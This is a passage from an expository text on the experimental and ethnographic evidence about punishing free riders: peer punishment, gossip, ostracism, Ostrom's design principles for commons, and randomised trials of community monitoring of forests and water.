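Guala also retells a story from Colin Turnbull's 1961 study of the Mbuti, who hunt in the forests of central Congo. The hunters place their nets in a long arc while others drive animals towards them. A man named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal, which made the group as a whole less likely to catch anything. The others insulted and laughed at him, and one of the leading men suggested that he could leave. Cephu apologised, and the group took all the meat from his camp.

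This was material punishment of a free rider, but it differed from laboratory punishment in two ways. Cephu faced nearly the whole group and had little chance of retaliating. The punishers also ate the meat, whereas in the standard game nobody benefits from the tokens a free rider loses. Later that evening, someone took food to Cephu's family.

### If threats work, punishment should be rare

Gächter replied that when the threat of punishment works, people seldom have to carry it out. Few people jump queues, for example, partly because they expect others to send them back. Gintis and Fehr similarly argued that tax enforcement matters even though most Americans never receive a penalty for evasion.

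As evidence, Gächter gave new details of the 50-round experiment. In the second half of the game, players who could punish each other contributed an average of 17.6 of their 20 tokens, compared with 6.4 for players who could not. Players used 14.2 percent of their opportunities to punish in the first 25 rounds but only 5.1 percent in the last 25. In the median group, nobody punished anyone after round 18, so an anthropologist who arrived in round 30 would have seen three people cooperating but no punishment to explain it.

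Guala objected that this reasoning lets defenders of strong reciprocity claim to be right whatever the evidence, since they had earlier described costly punishment as an established fact and now explained why nobody could find it. The objection is not decisive, because the reply can be tested. If punishment is rare because free riding is rare, people should still be ready to punish when someone does free ride. Researchers therefore need to look at what happens after each violation instead of counting punishments overall.

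The ethnographic evidence counts against the simplest version of the reply, that punishment is rare because the threat of it prevents shirking. Shirking does occur among the Ju/'hoansi, and people usually ignore it. Effective threats also would not explain why people who do punish give up so little to do it. A weaker version is still possible, because mild criticism may work only when people fear that something worse will follow. Ostrom's commentary describes communities that start with gentle reminders and keep heavier penalties in reserve.

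Tim Johnson, a political scientist, proposed two ways to test the reply directly. Researchers can change whether people can punish, or break a rule themselves and see who responds.

Johnson cited a 2008 experiment by Gerber and colleagues as an example of the first method. The researchers told randomly chosen American citizens that other people would receive their names, addresses and a record of whether they had voted in the coming election. Turnout was about 8 percentage points higher than in the control group, a relative increase of 27 percent. The result shows that exposure can change behaviour outside the laboratory. But as Guala pointed out, the experiment did not measure what punishing costs or whether anyone would pay to do it. The voters may have just wanted to avoid embarrassment.

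### Breaking rules in the Athens metro

Balafoutas and Nikiforakis staged 300 violations of rules against littering and standing on the left of an escalator, where people expect to be able to walk, in a central Athens metro station. The passers-by did not know they were part of an experiment and were unlikely to meet the offender again.

In a commentary, Nikiforakis reported that passers-by punished 35 of the 300 violations, or 11.7 percent. They punished 19.3 percent of the violations on escalators but only 4 percent of the littering, although the rule against littering was better established. In a questionnaire, people explained that they feared retaliation, which they thought was more likely from litterers than from people who blocked an escalator.

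Some people will therefore confront a stranger even when they have little to gain from that person's future behaviour. This is less clear on the escalators, where someone who objects may just want to get past. That could also help explain why people objected more often there.

These rates would be too low to prevent free riding in a typical public-goods game. If a free rider gains 12 tokens and has an 11.7 percent chance of being punished, the punishment would have to take away more than 100 tokens to deter free riding, but the free rider has only 44. The effort saved by littering is worth much less, so a small chance of an unpleasant scene may be enough to deter some people. Most people in Athens followed both rules. Nikiforakis thought punishment by strangers probably could not explain this by itself, since many people learn as children not to litter.

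Nikiforakis also warned against using evidence from small societies to draw conclusions about strangers. People who live together can retaliate for years, and a punisher may lose a useful friend, so punishing someone can be riskier in a small society than in a single encounter. The fear of retaliation in Athens suggests that punishing strangers also carries a substantial risk.

### Punishing together

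Other critics thought Guala had defined strong reciprocity too narrowly. Bowles, Boyd and colleagues agreed that the costlier forms of punishment are usually collective, but argued that even a small cost creates a second-order free-rider problem.

They gave examples from Australia. Among the Walbiri, the community decided whether someone had committed an offence, chose the punisher and appointed people to protect the punisher from revenge. Among the Aranda, elders sent groups of young men to execute wrongdoers. In two recorded cases, relatives of the person executed thought the execution unjustified and killed the young men who had carried it out. These cases show that punishing could be deadly for the punisher, but they do not show that such executions made people cooperate more.

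The most detailed case concerns the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who have no central political authority. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) studied a representative sample of 88 recent raids. Raiding parties contained several hundred warriors, most of whom were neither relatives nor everyday companions. Each man risked death for benefits that others shared, so he had good reason to hang back or desert. Some did, and the community punished them, sometimes with a collective beating. A news report, *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), adds that the punishers usually tied the offender to a tree before beating him.

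According to Bowles and colleagues, members of the community first decide whether the man has done wrong. If they decide he has, men of his age group beat him, even if he did not harm them personally. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* discusses the Turkana in relation to arrangements that lie between spontaneous punishment by bystanders and a modern state. Under such arrangements, third parties can organise punishment without a publicly funded police force.

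The Turkana study is good evidence that people can punish free riders in large groups without a government, but weaker evidence that punishers lose by doing so. Bowles and colleagues wrote that punishing takes time and effort and may damage valuable relationships, but they gave no measurements. Guala replied that the version of the study available at the time did not analyze these burdens, and that punishing as a group and fining offenders would both reduce them.

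It is also hard to tell how much the punishment contributes to cooperation, because a survey of raids cannot show how many men would have deserted without punishment. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Mathew collected the data over nine and a half months between 2008 and 2010, from men recruited in a town because the surrounding settlements were too dangerous. The evidence therefore presumably rests on what men remembered and were willing to report.

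The Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, are more reluctant to punish. Von Rueden and Gurven described a man who had committed two murders. His neighbours were afraid to act. Another community, with more influential men, sentenced him to a public whipping, but only after the second murder. One village prefers a childless person to do the whipping, because people could take revenge on a parent's children. Men in the top tenth for support from allies handled 66 percent of the disputes that a third party settled. Punishing may do such men little harm and bring them influence, so it is hard to class as strong reciprocity.

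Henrich and Chudek reported that in experiments in 24 small-scale societies, communities of fewer than about 50 people engaged in little or no costly punishment, and people in larger communities punished more. They agreed with Guala that scattered individual punishment does not explain how small societies maintain their norms, although they think it may matter more in larger ones. Researchers set the rules of these experiments, but the results make it harder to argue that costly punishment is common in small bands and that anthropologists have merely overlooked it.

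Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to call collective punishment. Guala grants that the anger seen in experiments is real and may motivate people to set up systems of punishment. But the evidence does not support the claim that individuals acting separately, at a loss to themselves, keep others cooperating. Guala compares strong reciprocity to electromagnetism, which is a real force but does not explain why aeroplanes fly.

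Two further studies connect behaviour in experiments with behaviour elsewhere, but neither observed anyone punishing a free rider outside the laboratory. In one, Brazilian shrimp fishers who contributed more in a public-goods game also cut larger holes in their traps, which let young shrimp escape. In the other, people who paid to cooperate and to punish in the laboratory were more likely to take part in party politics. Both findings suggest that the games measure lasting motives, as the narrow reading holds.

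### Gossip, ridicule and withdrawn help

People can respond to free riders more easily through gossip, which harms a free rider's reputation without a confrontation. Natalie Henrich found that Chaldeans in Detroit, a community with roots in Iraq, criticised one another openly over minor matters such as recycling but responded to serious offences with gossip. They greatly feared such gossip, and the people who spread it avoided the offender's anger.

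Feinberg and colleagues described experiments in which people became frustrated when they saw someone act selfishly, and felt better after warning that person's next partner. Some gave up part of their earnings to pass on the warning. In other experiments, people behaved less selfishly when they knew that an observer was likely to gossip about them. The anger that leads players to buy punishment points may therefore lead people to gossip when they can.

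Gossip can harm the person who spreads it. Adams and Mullen cited evidence that people who gossip negatively lose some of their listeners' trust. They also noted that employees who report wrongdoing may lose their jobs. Guala replied that hurt feelings matter to this debate only if they reflect a material loss, because otherwise they give non-punishers no advantage. That is right for the evolutionary argument, but a person deciding whether to speak up will care about hurt feelings as well as material losses.

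Ridicule is similarly easy when many people join in, as they did against Cephu. It works partly because shame is painful. The economist Don Ross suggested that language multiplies the effect, because people who never saw the offence can hear about it. It also makes forgiveness simple, so the group can regain a productive member once the offender has made amends.

Withdrawing help can be cheaper still. Suppose that helping a neighbour costs 2 tokens and is worth 6 to the neighbour. Refusing to help a free rider takes away 6 tokens, as would spending 2 tokens on punishment that removes 3 for each token spent, but the person who refuses keeps the 2 tokens. Refusal also targets the free rider, whereas withdrawing contributions to a public good hurts everyone. In a 2002 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, players could refuse to help those who had free ridden in a public-goods game, and free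 riders responded by contributing more. However, someone who sees only the refusal may mistake it for selfishness.

Costly punishment may still have a role alongside these methods. In a 2006 experiment by Rockenbach and Milinski, players contributed more when they could both punish and withhold help based on reputation, and they preferred groups with both options. Feinberg and colleagues cited the same experiment as evidence that people punish less when they have a cheaper alternative.

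How societies punish also depends on how people make a living. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* found that punishment through damage to reputation was associated with equality and the absence of food storage, although the researchers had expected it to be more common in larger, more stratified societies that stored food. One possible reason is that foragers who share food every day can choose their partners, so someone with a bad reputation quickly loses them. Material penalties were more common where people stored food and kept livestock, which they could hand over as fines.

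Gossip and withholding help work poorly against strangers. A passenger who drops litter in an Athens metro station needs no help from the other passengers and can leave before any gossip spreads. Strong reciprocity would be most useful in such encounters, but Balafoutas and Nikiforakis found that most people there did nothing.

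## How much does enforcing a commons depend on monitoring?

The passengers in the Athens metro could see who had dropped litter, but people who share a forest, a fishery or an irrigation channel often cannot see who is taking too much, so someone has to monitor use. In most laboratory games, players don't need to monitor each other because the experimenter tells them what everyone contributed, accurately and at no cost.

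### Who pays for the patrols?

Suppose ten households share a forest, and one is tempted to fell a protected tree. The tree is worth 10 to that household, and each of the other nine loses 2 if it is felled. Any of the nine can patrol the forest at a cost of 3. Each patrol has a 10 percent chance of catching the offender, who then pays a fine of 30.

| Patrols | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Fine needed to deter felling |
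|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 19% | 5.7 | 53 |
| 3 | 27% | 8.1 | 37 |
| 4 | 34% | 10.3 | 29 |

Four patrols deter the household because they raise the expected penalty above the 10 it would gain. They cost 12 in total and save the other households 18. But each household that patrols pays 3 to protect its own 2, so a selfish household will stay at home. Monitoring is therefore itself a public good, and people can free ride on it as they can on punishment.

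Patrolling costs the same whether or not everybody obeys the rules. In the simulation by Boyd and his co-authors, a fixed cost of this kind stopped punishment from helping cooperation evolve.

The households could patrol less if they charged larger fines. At a fine of 60, two patrols would be enough. But a poor household may be unable to pay a large fine, and a large fine does more damage if the patrol accuses the wrong household.

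Real inspections can be much rarer than in this example. Ostrom describes an experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis in ten Colombian villages, where people who depended on local resources played a harvesting game. In five villages, players could talk to one another. In the other five, the experimenters imposed a limit on harvesting and gave each player a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round, which Ostrom calls low but realistic for rural areas in developing countries. At those odds, a penalty must be more than 16 times the gain from cheating to deter a selfish player. Players under the imposed limit harvested more than those who could talk. Because the inspected players could not also talk to one another, this does not show that inspections are useless.

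Sousa (2010) studied a public-goods game in which punishment did not always take effect. The sanctions did not increase cooperation when enforcement was unlikely.

### Punishing on unreliable information

A monitor can also get things wrong. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni tested what happens when players must use unreliable reports to decide whom to punish. In Bonn, 192 participants played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each, a return of 0.4 and a punishment ratio of 3. Each player saw a report of what every other member had contributed. Each report had a 100, 90 or 50 percent chance of being accurate, depending on the version, and an inaccurate report showed a random number between 0 and 20. The players knew how reliable the reports were.

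The table compares these groups with groups that could not punish. The figures for accurate reports without punishment come from Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's earlier sessions in the same laboratory.

| Accuracy of reports | Could players punish? | Average contribution | Share of opportunities in which players punished | Normalized efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 0.56 |
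| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 0.46 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 0.10 |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | – | 0.46 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | 0.44 |

Players punished about twice as often when half the reports of others' contributions were false as when all were accurate. Grechenig and his co-authors had expected people to punish less when they might hit an innocent player. Each punishment was only slightly milder, averaging 1.8 points instead of 2.2. Groups with these unreliable reports would have been much better off without any punishment.

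Unreliable reports expose cooperators to a lot of wrongful punishment. If a player contributes all 20 tokens, a false report can only understate the contribution, and each of the other three members receives a separate report. The chance that at least one of them sees a figure that is too low in any round is 27 percent when reports are 90 percent accurate and 88 percent when they are 50 percent accurate.

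Wrongful punishment also led cooperators to contribute less. For each point of punishment they received, players who had given less than the average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while players who had given the average or more cut theirs by about 0.5. These responses did not differ significantly with the accuracy of the reports, so there is no sign that cooperators made allowances for punishers misled by inaccurate reports.

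False reports also weaken deterrence because they look almost the same whatever a player really contributed. If punishers respond to reports as before, contributing everything spares a player only about half as much punishment at 50 percent accuracy as at full accuracy.

Errors in one report out of ten hardly affected contributions, but they may have prevented the usual improvement in earnings over time. In the last five rounds, normalized efficiency was 0.69 when reports were fully accurate and 0.44 when they were 90 percent accurate. With only 12 groups in each version, this difference was not quite statistically significant.

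### Do errors matter less in a long game?

Punishment often needs more than ten rounds for its benefits to exceed its costs, so Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied monitoring errors in a game of 50 rounds. They had 339 students in Sydney play in fixed groups of three. The rules closely followed Gächter, Renner and Sefton's 50-round experiment, except that players had to contribute either all 20 tokens or nothing. In half the versions, a public record wrongly showed a contributor as a free rider 10 percent of the time, but it never showed a free rider as a contributor.

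Players played with no punishment, ordinary punishment at a ratio of 3, or strong punishment at a ratio of 6. Ordinary punishment could take away no more than the target had earned that round, while strong punishment had no limit. The table gives averages in tokens per player per round.

| Punishment | Contributions, accurate records | Contributions, 10% errors | Net earnings, accurate records | Net earnings, 10% errors |
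|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

When the records contained errors, groups with ordinary punishment earned about 3 tokens a round less than groups without punishment, although they contributed more than twice as much. Earnings had levelled off by the second half of the game, so extra rounds would probably not have helped. However, the loss was statistically significant only in a regression, not in a simpler comparison of group averages.

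Even if all three group members contribute in every round of this game, at least one will wrongly look like a free rider in about 27 percent of rounds, or 13 or 14 out of 50. Contributors who were punished were less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was weaker when their record had been wrong, perhaps because they could see that the punishers had been misled.

When the records contained errors, strong punishment raised contributions just enough to make up for the damage it did, leaving players about as well off as they were without punishment. With accurate records, it significantly raised earnings. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for some of the harm from poor monitoring, but in this experiment they worked better when monitoring was good.

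Another possible remedy is to take the power to punish away from individual players, though this does not give whoever punishes better information. Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, studied centralized punishment over 30 rounds with unreliable information. Centralizing punishment ended perverse punishment but did not increase cooperation.

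### What lasting commons have in common

Monitoring is central to Ostrom's theory of the commons. In the mid-1980s, a committee of the US National Research Council collected research on shared resources from scholars in many fields. Ostrom's team then screened more than 500 case studies for those that described the users, their rules and strategies, and the condition of the resource. They recorded the same variables for 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of fishers.

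Ostrom first hoped to find the particular rules that made a commons succeed. Her team found 112 different rules for deciding who could harvest what, where and when, but none worked everywhere. She therefore looked for broader features that lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, and published them in 1990 as "design principles". The people using these systems had not necessarily thought in those terms.

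The table paraphrases an updated version by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Fit with local conditions | Rules suit the local environment and society, and people bear costs in proportion to their benefits |
| Collective choice | Most of the people affected can help make and change the rules |
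| Monitoring | The users, or people accountable to them, check what users take and contribute, and also check the condition of the resource |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start very low and rise if someone keeps breaking a rule |
| Conflict resolution | People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally |
| Recognition of rights | The government accepts that users may make their own rules |
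| Nested organisation | If the resource belongs to a larger system, organisations at several levels share the work |

The principle on monitoring covers both users' behavior and the condition of the resource, because a forest can shrink even when every household follows the rules. In that case the harvest limit is too high, and patrols that look only for offenders will miss the problem. Under the principle, monitors should also be accountable to the users, who suffer if the monitors are lazy or take bribes.

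Graduated sanctions make sense if monitors sometimes accuse the wrong person. Suppose a monitor reports 90 percent of offenders each season but also 10 percent of people who obey the rules. If a heavy penalty requires reports in two successive seasons, it will fall on 81 percent of persistent offenders but only 1 percent of people who obeyed in both seasons, assuming the errors are independent.

Grechenig and his co-authors, by contrast, argue from their experiment that a group should impose either the full penalty or, if the information is too poor, none, because mild penalties under uncertainty did not sustain cooperation. But their players could not follow anyone's record from one round to the next, so they could not let evidence build up before punishing harshly. The result counts against mild punishment on poor evidence, but the experiment did not test penalties that increase with repeated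 offences.

In the case studies, Ostrom's team found no harvesters who used the "grim trigger" familiar from the folk theorem, the threat to stop cooperating for good after a single violation. In every self-organised system, users instead monitored one another and penalised individual rule-breakers.

### How well have the principles held up?

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás also checked the principles against later research in a 2010 review. According to Ostrom, they analysed over 100 studies, and two-thirds of these confirmed that robust systems had most of the principles while failed systems did not. Ostrom thought many of the dissenting researchers had interpreted the principles too rigidly.

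This is good evidence that the principles describe many successful commons, but it does not show how much each one contributes. The principles tend to occur together, so a lasting system with monitors usually has other advantages. Some principles are also loosely worded, so a researcher who knows that a system has survived may be more inclined to see them in it.

The history of some of the cases is also uncertain. In *Dangers of Commonism, or Ostrom vs. the Commonizers*, Thessfeld, McGinnis and Cole (2024) cite the Spanish irrigation systems that Ostrom studied. Whatever their origins, an urban oligarchy controlled irrigation throughout Valencia by the early modern period, so farmers there may have obeyed the rules partly because powerful people enforced them. Thessfeld and her co-authors also stress that Ostrom devoted a chapter of her 1990 book to failed and fragile commons, and never claimed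 that communities could always manage a resource.

Wai Fung Lam found that farmer-run irrigation systems in Nepal were in better repair, delivered more water to farmers at the far end and produced larger harvests than government-run ones, after allowing for environmental differences. A later analysis of 229 systems also found that farmers' systems performed better. The farmers appointed monitors and penalised people who broke the rules, but they also met regularly and wrote the rules themselves, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to monitoring.

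### Paying whoever catches the offender

For centuries, villages in the Italian Alps governed their common woods and pastures with written charters. As the economists Marco Casari and Charles Plott described in 2003, a villager who caught someone breaking the rules could keep part of the fine, so fines helped pay for monitoring.

In the ten-household example, suppose that whoever catches an offender keeps a third of the fine of 30. If five households are felling trees, a patrol catches half an offender on average and earns 5, which is more than the 3 it costs. If only two are felling, it earns 2, which is less than it costs. Households acting only out of self-interest would therefore patrol only while more than three households were breaking the rules. If whoever caught an offender kept the whole fine, a patrol would cover its cost even with a single offender.

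A reward for catching rule-breakers can limit overuse of a forest, but it cannot eliminate overuse among selfish villagers, because they would have no reason to patrol if everyone obeyed. Eliminating it would require villagers who patrol for other reasons, such as anger at cheats.

Casari and Plott tested the idea in a laboratory harvesting game. Players could pay to inspect one another, and an inspector collected a fine from anyone found to have taken too much. Groups used the resource more efficiently with these inspections than without them. Unlike in ordinary peer punishment, inspectors can profit from punishing and cannot fine a player who has kept to the limit. The rule is a good example of the cost-saving institutions Guala has in mind.

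### Do well-monitored forests do better?

The largest body of field evidence comes from forests. In 1992, Ostrom's colleagues began developing a research programme to collect the same information about forests and their users in many countries. Because trees grow differently in different climates, the forester or ecologist who supervised the measurements at each site rates the forest's density on a five-point scale, from very sparse to very abundant.

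In a 2005 study of 178 groups of forest users, Gibson, Williams and Ostrom found that groups that monitored more had denser forests. The correlation was strong and remained after accounting for whether the users had a formal organisation, how heavily they depended on the forest and how much social capital they had (roughly, how well connected and trusting they were).

Legal protection seemed to matter less. In a 2006 comparison of 163 forests, Tanya Hayes found no statistically significant difference in density between the 76 under official government protection and the other 87. A law against felling does little if nobody checks whether people obey it. Governments may also have chosen to protect forests that were already degraded.

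Monitoring may protect trees, but it could also correlate with forest density because people guard a forest more carefully when it has more trees worth stealing. A village with capable leaders may organise patrols and also replant, settle disputes and keep outsiders away. Studies of change over time are somewhat more informative. Chhatre and Agrawal examined how the condition of 152 forests had changed, and found that forests likely to regenerate tended to have strong local enforcement. But communities had chosen this enforcement, and the same forests also tended to be small or medium-sized and to have little commercial value.

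In a 2010 study, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld examined 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia, using an experiment to identify conditional cooperators and a survey to measure how much time people spent on patrol. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, and conditional cooperators spent more time monitoring than free riders did.

This suggests that conditional cooperators may do the work of monitoring when selfish people would not. It is also some of the best evidence that behaviour in these games is related to how well people manage a real commons. However, Rustagi and his co-authors could not assign conditional cooperators to groups at random. People who live beside a well-run forest may become conditional cooperators because they learn to expect cooperation.

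### Randomised trials in six countries

To find out whether monitoring itself improves a commons, researchers have to introduce it in randomly chosen communities and not in others. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated trials of this kind in 747 communities. Purohit's summary, *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, gives the details of each trial.

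| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Felling by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Felling by residents | 60 | 50 |

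Governments or non-governmental organisations helped set up the programmes, which lasted 12 to 15 months. They trained local monitors and paid them to report on the resource every month or quarter. Residents then learned the results from posters, leaflets or meetings. Some communities also received other help, such as training in negotiation.

Slough and colleagues pooled the results of all six trials and found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased users' knowledge and satisfaction, all by modest amounts. It had no consistent effect on stewardship (people's norms against damaging the resource and their willingness to help protect it), which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. Monitoring benefited the resource most where overuse was most serious.

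These results are stronger evidence than the forest correlations that monitoring can reduce overuse, but they also suggest that monitoring alone does not greatly improve a commons. The correlations may suggest a larger effect because well-organised communities are more likely to monitor. But a trial lasting about a year may also miss benefits that take longer to appear, especially in a forest. The programmes also mainly supplied information and did not give every community new penalties.

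Because the programmes paid the monitors, the trials also provide little evidence of whether communities would pay for monitoring themselves. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring* notes that many earlier environmental monitoring programmes stopped working when their funding ended.

Even with payment, communities did not always carry out the monitoring. In five of the six countries, at least 80 percent of the communities assigned to monitoring carried it out in every quarter. In Brazil, the share was much lower and fell during the year. The organisations running the programme had a weaker local presence there, and the measuring equipment did not work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that communities were less likely to start monitoring if their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate.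 Organising monitors is itself a collective-action problem, and communities that struggle to solve such problems may be the ones that need monitoring most.

### When people cut trees somewhere else

The Ugandan trial gives a reason for caution even where monitoring is carried out. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) describes how six residents in each monitored village walked set paths into the forest every month, recorded signs of felling, grazing and charcoal burning, and presented their findings at a village meeting. Most of Ostrom's other principles, including graduated sanctions, already applied at least partly in these villages. Outsiders patrolled three-quarters of the villages at least once a week, but residents volunteered as monitors in only 8 percent. The trial therefore tested whether monitoring by residents added anything to existing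 rules and patrols.

Overall, monitoring did not measurably reduce forest use. Satellite images suggested that villages with monitors lost 0.2 percent of the forest in the monitored areas, compared with 0.4 percent in villages without monitors. The difference was only about 450 square metres per village, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. But in nearby areas that monitors rarely or never visited, villages with monitoring lost an estimated 12,600 square metres more forest than the others.

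Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that some villagers moved their felling to places where they were less likely to face sanctions. If so, the threat of detection deterred felling, but only where the monitors went. This displacement probably does not explain the whole increase in loss outside the monitored areas, since the extra loss there was 28 times the saving inside them. In a trial that measured only the monitored paths, the programme would have looked like a modest success.

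A longer programme in Namibia also changed behaviour without improving the resource. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) used a randomised trial to evaluate four years of support for communities that managed shared grazing land. The programme led to large and lasting improvements in eight of 13 measures of social life and behaviour. But its effects on land health, cattle productivity and household finances were negative or absent, possibly because the communities could not control grazing on their land.

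## Can excluding people do the work of punishing them?

Monitors can identify free riders, but the group still has to make free riding unprofitable. Instead of fining free riders, a group can expel them or refuse to let them in. *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2019) mentions villages in Switzerland and Japan that could banish people for misusing communal land. But a group can only exclude people from a good it can withhold. Unions, for example, are usually not allowed to deny individuals the working conditions they negotiate.

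### What expulsion costs

Suppose three players in the four-player game each contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. If the others expel the free rider, that player keeps 20 tokens a round but gets nothing from the common project.

| What the contributors do | Each contributor earns | The free rider earns | All four earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Spend 2 tokens each on punishment, at a ratio of 3 | 22 | 26 | 92 |
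| Expel the free rider from a pure public good | 24 | 20 | 92 |
| Expel the free rider and divide that player's share | 32 | 20 | 116 |

When a group excludes a free rider from a pure public good, nobody else can use the free rider's share. Each contributed token still earns each remaining member 0.4, so the contributors neither gain nor lose. If the group instead divides a fixed sum, such as a firm's profit, the three contributors split the free rider's 24 tokens and gain 8 each.

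The threat of expulsion is a strong deterrent early in the game. A member who free rides gains 12 tokens once, then loses 12 in every later round in which the others would have cooperated. Free riding is therefore unprofitable if at least two such rounds remain, but the threat has no effect in the last round.

Carrying out a threat of expulsion costs the group more when the offender contributes something. With a pure public good, expelling a member who gives 5 tokens costs each of the others 2 tokens a round. They gain only if they would otherwise have cut their own contributions below 10. Expelling a member who gives 10 or more pays only if it frightens others into contributing. But when the group divides a fixed sum, three full contributors gain by expelling anyone who gives less than they do.

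### Voting people out

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) had 128 students at Brown University play in groups of 16. Each student had 10 experimental dollars a period for 15 periods, and every dollar contributed earned each group member 0.2 dollars. After every period except the last, members could vote to expel one another. Expulsion required votes from at least half of the current members and lasted for the rest of the game. Expelled players received only 5 dollars a period and played a separate game with one another.

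| Version | Contributions in the first period | Later contributions | Average number expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | Fell to 8% | – |
| Expulsion, after playing without it | 83% | Rose to about 98% | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, played first | 87% | 90–94% until the last period | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, played a second time | 95% | Reached 100% | 1.25 |

Average earnings were higher in every game with expulsion than in any game without it, even when the average included players who had been voted out. Members often took votes against them as a warning. When the votes fell short of expulsion, the target's next contribution rose by about 0.4 dollars per vote.

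Each member who voted for a successful expulsion paid 0.25 experimental dollars, or about one US cent. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, even a small direct cost destroys the threat of ostracism, so selfish players should never have voted to expel anyone. But the fee was low enough that mild annoyance could have outweighed it. The larger cost was the loss of the expelled members' contributions, which were typically just over 6 dollars in their last period before expulsion and worth about 1.20 a period to each of the others.

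Low contributors voted against other low contributors more often than high contributors did. This resembles the hypocrisy that Heckathorn described.

Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, tested expulsion in smaller groups, where losing a member matters more. In Bonn, 96 students in groups of six played ten periods with expulsion and ten without. Each player had 10 tokens a period, and the return was 0.6. Voting was free, and three votes were enough to expel someone from a group of five or six. Expelled players kept their 10 tokens a period but could not rejoin the group.

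The groups expelled 33 of the 96 students. Those who remained contributed more than 80 percent of their tokens after the first few periods. The average was still around 70 percent when expelled players were counted as contributing nothing. In the version without expulsion, contributions fell sharply. *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (2010) reports that expulsion raised contributions significantly except in the first and last periods, and also raised net earnings.

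Both experiments made cooperation unusually valuable. A contributed token was worth 3.2 tokens to a full group in the first experiment and 3.6 in the second, compared with 1.6 in the usual four-player game. Groups could therefore lose several members and still earn more than groups whose cooperation had collapsed.

### Is the option worth paying for?

Dannenberg and colleagues used a lower value of 2 tokens. Groups of five played four phases of five rounds, with 10 tokens each per round and a return of 0.4. Before each phase, members voted on whether to allow expulsion. Allowing it was free in one version and reduced everyone's endowment to 8 tokens in the other. Expelled players returned at the start of the next phase.

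| Rules | Contributions, as a share of the endowment | Average earnings, including expelled players |
|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 41% | 14.1 |
| Free option to expel | 76% | 15.7 |
| Option that costs 2 tokens per player | 74% | 12.4 |

The free option to expel players raised normalized efficiency from 0.41 to 0.57. The contribution figures overstate the improvement because they leave out expelled players. When the option cost 2 tokens, its benefits did not cover the fee, and efficiency fell to 0.24. Yet by the last phase, 12 of 23 groups chose the paid option, compared with 22 of 23 when it was free.

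Groups that chose expulsion do not seem to have contributed more only because they were already more cooperative. Groups on which the experimenters imposed it contributed only slightly less, and the difference was not statistically significant. The departure of low contributors does not fully explain the increase either, because contributions were still higher with expulsion when Dannenberg and colleagues left the lowest contributors in groups without expulsion out of the comparison.

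About a tenth of groups shrank to two members by the end of a phase. At a return of 0.4, two players who each contribute all 10 of their tokens get back only 8 each, so a group of two gains nothing by cooperating.

In all three experiments, contributions dropped at the end, when the threat of expulsion disappeared. Cinyabuguma and colleagues contrast this with the much milder decline in groups that could talk or that brought high contributors together. They suggest that relying on the threat kept players from learning to trust one another.

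### Expulsion and fines

Few experiments have compared expulsion with fines directly. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes 15-round games with a single expulsion vote after round five. In one version, players could also vote to punish the remaining members after round ten. The threat of punishment raised contributions before that vote, so fines can increase contributions further when a group has few chances to expel people.

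Across separate experiments, expulsion seems to raise earnings more reliably than peer punishment, perhaps partly because voting cost little or nothing, while players had to pay to fine one another. Expulsion also requires several people to agree, so one spiteful player cannot impose it. Dannenberg and colleagues found that groups expelled only their lowest contributors, although some votes went to others. Cinyabuguma and colleagues found almost the same. However, Cinyabuguma and colleagues' students were in the United States and Maier-Rigaud and colleagues' were in Bonn, and students in Boston and Bonn also rarely punished cooperators in Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's experiment. Majority voting might protect cooperators less well where many people want to punish them.

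Groups may also expel someone by mistake. If a monitor wrongly reports contributors 10 percent of the time and one report is enough for expulsion, someone who always contributes has a 65 percent chance of being expelled within ten rounds. Requiring two reports in a row, as under graduated sanctions, cuts the chance to 8 percent.

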